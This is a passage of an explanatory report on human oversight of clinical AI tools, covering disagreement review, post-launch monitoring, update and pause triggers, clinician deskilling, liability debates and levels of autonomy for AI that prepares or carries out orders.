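| Who decides | Wrong decisions in 500 cases |
|---|---|
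| First clinician | 47.5 |
| Model | 37.5 |
| Second clinician settles disagreements, right in 80% | 21.5 |
| Second clinician settles disagreements, right in 60% | 35.5 |

The benefit depends heavily on the second clinician's accuracy, and disputed cases are likely to be hard. At 60% accuracy, six hours of work leaves the hospital only slightly better off than if it had always followed the model. The closest evidence from live use comes from the second-look alerts in German mammography screening, but that programme did not test review by an independent second clinician.

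The method also depends on keeping the first clinician's answers from the model. If the model were given her answers and repeated half of her 40 errors, the second clinician would never receive those 20 cases. Even with a fully independent model, he would not see the 7.5 cases in which the model and the first clinician gave the same wrong answer, so a random sample of the cases where they agree needs checking too.

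## Monitoring the tool after launch and assigning responsibility

Published accounts of AI tools cover clinicians' work before launch in much more detail than their work after it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use. The reviewers also published a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

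Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", but the finding doesn't show that. A hospital may monitor a tool without the study mentioning it, especially if the study was written soon after launch. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of deployments, finding no formal mechanism in any of them would be compatible with up to 22% of deployments having one. Some monitoring does exist, since Penda Health tracked unresolved red alerts during its rollout in Kenya.

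Other reviews also found little work on what happens to AI tools after launch. *A Scoping Review of AI/ML Algorithm Updating Practices for Model Continuity* (2025) reports that only 9% of 390 studies stated an intention or method to update their model, but 98% of the models were still in research, so most were not yet in use. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) searched for studies of clinicians' role after deployment and found 15 among 3,466 records.

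Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources that described how to monitor clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the method in practice, so a hospital has to design much of its own monitoring routine.

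### A monitoring routine

Each month, clinicians should judge a random sample of outputs and the cases that users or software flagged. Flagged cases are more likely to contain errors, so the team has to count them separately.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 300 | 51 | 17% |
| Not flagged | 12,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% |

The tool's error rate is about 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%, since flagged outputs make up a fifth of all outputs. The rows add up to 57 errors in 600 reviews, a higher rate of 9.5%, because half of the reviews are of flagged outputs. At two minutes each, the reviews take 20 hours a month.

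Users' ratings can't replace the random sample, because users rated less than 1% of answers once the Brussels assistant opened to the whole hospital. Reviewers also record whether the treating clinician corrected each wrong output, which gives the catch rate. Using several measures together helps the team locate a problem.

| Change | Possible causes | What clinicians check |
|---|---|---|
| More errors in the random sample | New model version, new prompt, faulty data | Whether the errors began on a particular date |
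| Predicted risks no longer match outcomes | Different patients, different treatment | Charts of patients with high and low scores |
| More overrides | More false alerts, tired staff | Whether a sample of overrides was justified |
| Lower catch rate | Less careful review, errors that are harder to see | The errors that users missed |

Andersen and colleagues ask how many patients a tool must misclassify before anyone can detect a drop in performance. Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen outputs a month, the usual error rate is 5%, and the team investigates if 17 or more are wrong. If the error rate stays at 5%, this rule will cause a false alarm about once every three and a half years. If the rate doubles to 10%, the team has a 79% chance of noticing in the first full month.

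With only 50 outputs a month and a limit of six errors, that chance falls to 38%. Each month of delay means about 750 extra wrong outputs. The catch rate takes even longer to measure, because 200 outputs contain only about ten errors at the usual rate. The team should therefore combine several months of data.

Problems that affect one group of patients are even easier to miss. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample of 300 outputs will include about 15 from that group. Even if all 15 are right, the true error rate for the group could be as high as 18%. The team can review extra cases from small groups, as long as it weights them correctly when calculating the overall error rate.

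The choice of outcome also matters. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses a risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients because it used healthcare costs to represent need. Checking how well such a model predicts costs would not reveal the problem, because lower spending on a patient does not mean she is less ill.

Software can check for some changes daily without waiting for clinicians' judgements. Andersen and colleagues describe methods that track the model's inputs, its outputs or the weight it gives each input. A sudden rise in missing lactate results, for example, may mean that a data feed has broken. A simple count of outputs would have shown that the Toronto kidney model flagged every scan during its silent trial. But these signals don't measure accuracy, and Andersen and colleagues caution that their relation to performance is highly unpredictable.

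The usual accuracy measures can also change for harmless reasons. In the earlier sepsis example, positive predictive value fell from 30% to 7% when the tool moved to a unit with fewer cases. One source in Andersen and colleagues' review recommends lift, which is positive predictive value divided by the share of patients with the condition. Lift also changes in the example, rising from 5.9 to 7.5, so the team should record how common the condition is alongside whichever measure it uses.

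### When good treatment makes a model look wrong

A model can seem to get worse because clinicians act on its warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate without early treatment. The tool's 135 alerts cover 40 of these 50 patients.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment prevents half of the 40 events | Treatment prevents three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after an alert | 40 | 20 | 10 |
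| Events without an alert | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 30% | 15% | 7% |

The model is equally good in all three columns, and the patients do best in the last one. A team that looked only at the figures might recalibrate the model to predict lower risks. Some patients would then fall below the alert threshold, miss the early treatment and get worse.

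A false sepsis alert can also end up looking correct. Some definitions of sepsis count a patient as having a suspected infection if a doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics. If the alert prompts those orders, the patient may meet the definition.

Clinicians can help by judging whether the patient was already ill when the alert appeared, using only information from before treatment. They can also compare similar patients on wards that do not yet have the tool. Randomly hiding a small share of alerts would give a clearer answer, but this is hard to justify if staff already rely on them. Andersen and colleagues note that monitoring patients' outcomes may sometimes be better than monitoring the accuracy of the predictions. But the Kenyan trial showed that detecting a modest effect on outcomes takes very many patients.

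### Updates, audits and pauses

The team should agree in advance what each kind of change will trigger.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Predicted risks stay too high or too low, but the ranking of patients is still good | Rule out the effect of treatment, then recalibrate and review the threshold |
| The vendor changes the model, the prompt or the documents it can look up | Rerun the test set before release, then review more outputs than usual for a month |
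| The hospital changes a laboratory machine, a guideline or the wards that use the tool | Test the tool again on the patients affected |
| The catch rate falls | Examine the missed errors, then improve case review or restrict the tool |
| An error causes serious harm, or errors rise sharply without explanation | Pause the tool and investigate |

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, supports similar triggers for AI tools that carry out clinical reviews. According to Physicians Practice (2026), it wants audits after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines, as well as a comprehensive review every year.

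A vendor can change an LLM without changing anything on the clinician's screen. The hospital's contract should require advance notice of changes, a version number with every output, and time to test the new version before the vendor retires the old one. The hospital can also run a fixed set of cases every week to detect unannounced changes. It should run each case several times, as in prompt testing.

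A more accurate version of a model can still make oversight harder. Suppose the old version is wrong in 75 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians are also wrong in 15 of those. The new version is wrong in only 50, but clinicians are also wrong in 20 of those. The model makes a third fewer errors, but both the model and the clinician are wrong in more cases. This is a reason to repeat Amoei and colleagues' paired-error audit after a major update.

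Clinicians' corrections can lead to an update. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* gives the example of a hospital that logs overrides of wrong drug doses and retrains the model on them. Someone has to check the overrides first, because the model will learn any mistaken ones too. The review also proposes ways to correct the AI without retraining, such as letting clinicians adjust an input or a prediction. Removing an out-of-date kidney result from the inputs, for example, is easy to understand and log. The review also suggests letting clinicians adjust the model's internal settings, which is riskier because the hospital has not tested the model with those settings.

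The nurse or doctor in charge of a shift needs the authority to stop using the tool on their ward, and the informatics specialist on call needs the authority and the technical access to switch it off everywhere. Neither should have to wait for the vendor or a committee meeting. The safety committee can then decide when to restart the tool. Restarting should take more evidence than pausing, because a needless pause usually means a few hours of extra work, provided staff can still do the task without the tool.

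### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. This would weaken case review, which depends on clinicians knowing the right answer when the AI is wrong. In Amoei and colleagues' invented audit, clinicians were right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model got wrong. If they lost skill and were right in only 50, the errors shared by clinician and model would rise from 15 to 25, even though the model had not changed.

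The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help find polyps. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had introduced AI, the date of the examination determined whether the doctors used it. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in the three months before and after the introduction.

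| Colonoscopies | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who had grown used to AI became less attentive or less motivated when they worked without it.

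The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed. The detection rate was lower than before even with AI, so loss of skill may not fully explain the drop, although the AI might have made up for only part of that loss. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

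*AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians surveyed used AI professionally and 88% were concerned about losing skills. The survey did not measure their skills. Hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026).

As a possible safeguard, a hospital could schedule some work without AI and measure the results. It would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one in Poland. A large department could reach that number, but it is too high for judging individual doctors. Where clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, the hospital can track how often that first judgement is right. This takes little extra work, but it may not show how clinicians would perform alone, since they know the AI's advice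 is coming.

### Who answers for a missed error

In the earlier example, a doctor lowers an antibiotic dose because an LLM relied on a two-year-old kidney result. Suppose the infection then spreads and harms the patient. The vendor built a tool that used the result without checking its date, and the hospital approved the tool without setting a date limit. The doctor signed the order, though the hospital may have left them too little time to check the result.

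Agyei separates four kinds of responsibility in a case like this: legal liability, professional accountability, governance by the institution and oversight by regulators. A court might find the doctor negligent while the hospital leaves the date limit unset, so the same error happens again. Agyei proposes assigning duties throughout a tool's life to monitor it, investigate incidents, and inform and compensate patients, but existing law does not necessarily impose all of these duties.

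In October 2026, the AMA published a brief on how to divide responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when they do not control much of the tool's development and deployment (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which one party agrees to cover the other's losses from a legal claim (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

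In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI that they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires physicians to use a product, the AMA thinks the organisation or the vendor should be responsible for the resulting harm. One of its examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify.

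The AMA represents doctors, so its position is not surprising, but the evidence on catch rates gives it some support. In the experiment with drafted messages, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors. If most trained reviewers miss an error, blaming the one who happened to review it will do little to prevent the next. But a doctor with no liability has one less reason to check. The experiments carried no legal risk, so they can't show whether the threat of a lawsuit improves checking.

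The protection would depend largely on what "as intended" means. If a vendor's instructions tell clinicians to verify every output, a doctor who misses an error may not have used the tool as intended, and she could lose the protection when she needs it.

Existing law offers doctors less protection. The AMA warns them in *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely* that they can be held liable for decisions informed by AI. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such an agreement can therefore help shift responsibility to clinicians without improving their ability to find errors.

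Other courts may decide differently. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The *JAMA* viewpoint *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) says that guidance from reputable bodies may help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. It names the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. A hospital that ignored such guidance could then find it harder to defend itself.

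An injured patient may still struggle to win a lawsuit. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, who co-wrote a report on the subject, said that it can be hard to get information about how an AI works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the harm, according to Medical Brief. The parties may also blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted the liability. Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School, who also co-wrote the report, said that courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. The hospital's oversight log would help in either case.

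Monitoring is another duty that each group would rather leave to someone else. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because opaque systems make flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, which represents US device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Vendors can compare results across many hospitals, but a hospital has the charts and the clinicians who know what happened to its patients. The contract should specify who reviews the sample, who pays for the review and how quickly each side must report a fault.

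### When AI prepares or carries out orders

So far, the clinician has decided whether to act on the AI's output. Some tools can now prepare orders, message patients and start a series of tasks. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Name | Example for an antibiotic dose |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the latest kidney result and its date |
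| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a lower dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order, which a doctor must authorise |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose within agreed limits without asking |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Monitors the patient and keeps adjusting treatment |

A level applies to one task and action in a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The same tool could be at A3 for ordering a repeat blood test and A1 for changing a drug.

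At A2, unlike A1, the AI prepares actions that the system can carry out. Liu and Liu say that a clinician must then give explicit, informed authorisation for each case. A doctor can ignore bad advice at A1 and keep her plan, but at A2 she can put a wrong dose into effect by approving it too quickly. The draft order should therefore show the patient's kidney result and its date beside the authorisation button.

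Clinicians approve each case at A2 but not at A3. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prepared orders are wrong and clinicians catch 40% of the wrong ones when they review them, roughly the rate in Kenya. Six wrong orders then go through at A2, and all ten go through at A3 unless an automatic check stops them. At A3, set-up oversight therefore has to replace case review.

Monthly sampling is too slow for this. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of errors in a sample of 200 rises from two to four, a difference that could easily be chance. An A3 tool needs automatic limits that apply before the order takes effect. For instance, the tool could return to A1 whenever the kidney result is more than two days old. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending actions in this way when the conditions for safe use no longer hold.

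They would also have each hospital write an "automation scope of practice", which lists what the AI may do and under what conditions, and a safety case that links those permissions to local evidence and states the remaining risks. These documents would make responsibility clearer at A3, where no doctor has approved the individual order. The people who set the limits, accepted the evidence and agreed to monitor the tool would be accountable for that order.

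Liu and Liu stress that tools don't have to become more autonomous, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. Their scale needs independent testing, including whether different people would give the same tool the same level. For example, a hospital might call a tool A2 because a doctor clicks to approve each order, but if she approves 200 an hour without opening a chart, the tool is working much more like A3.
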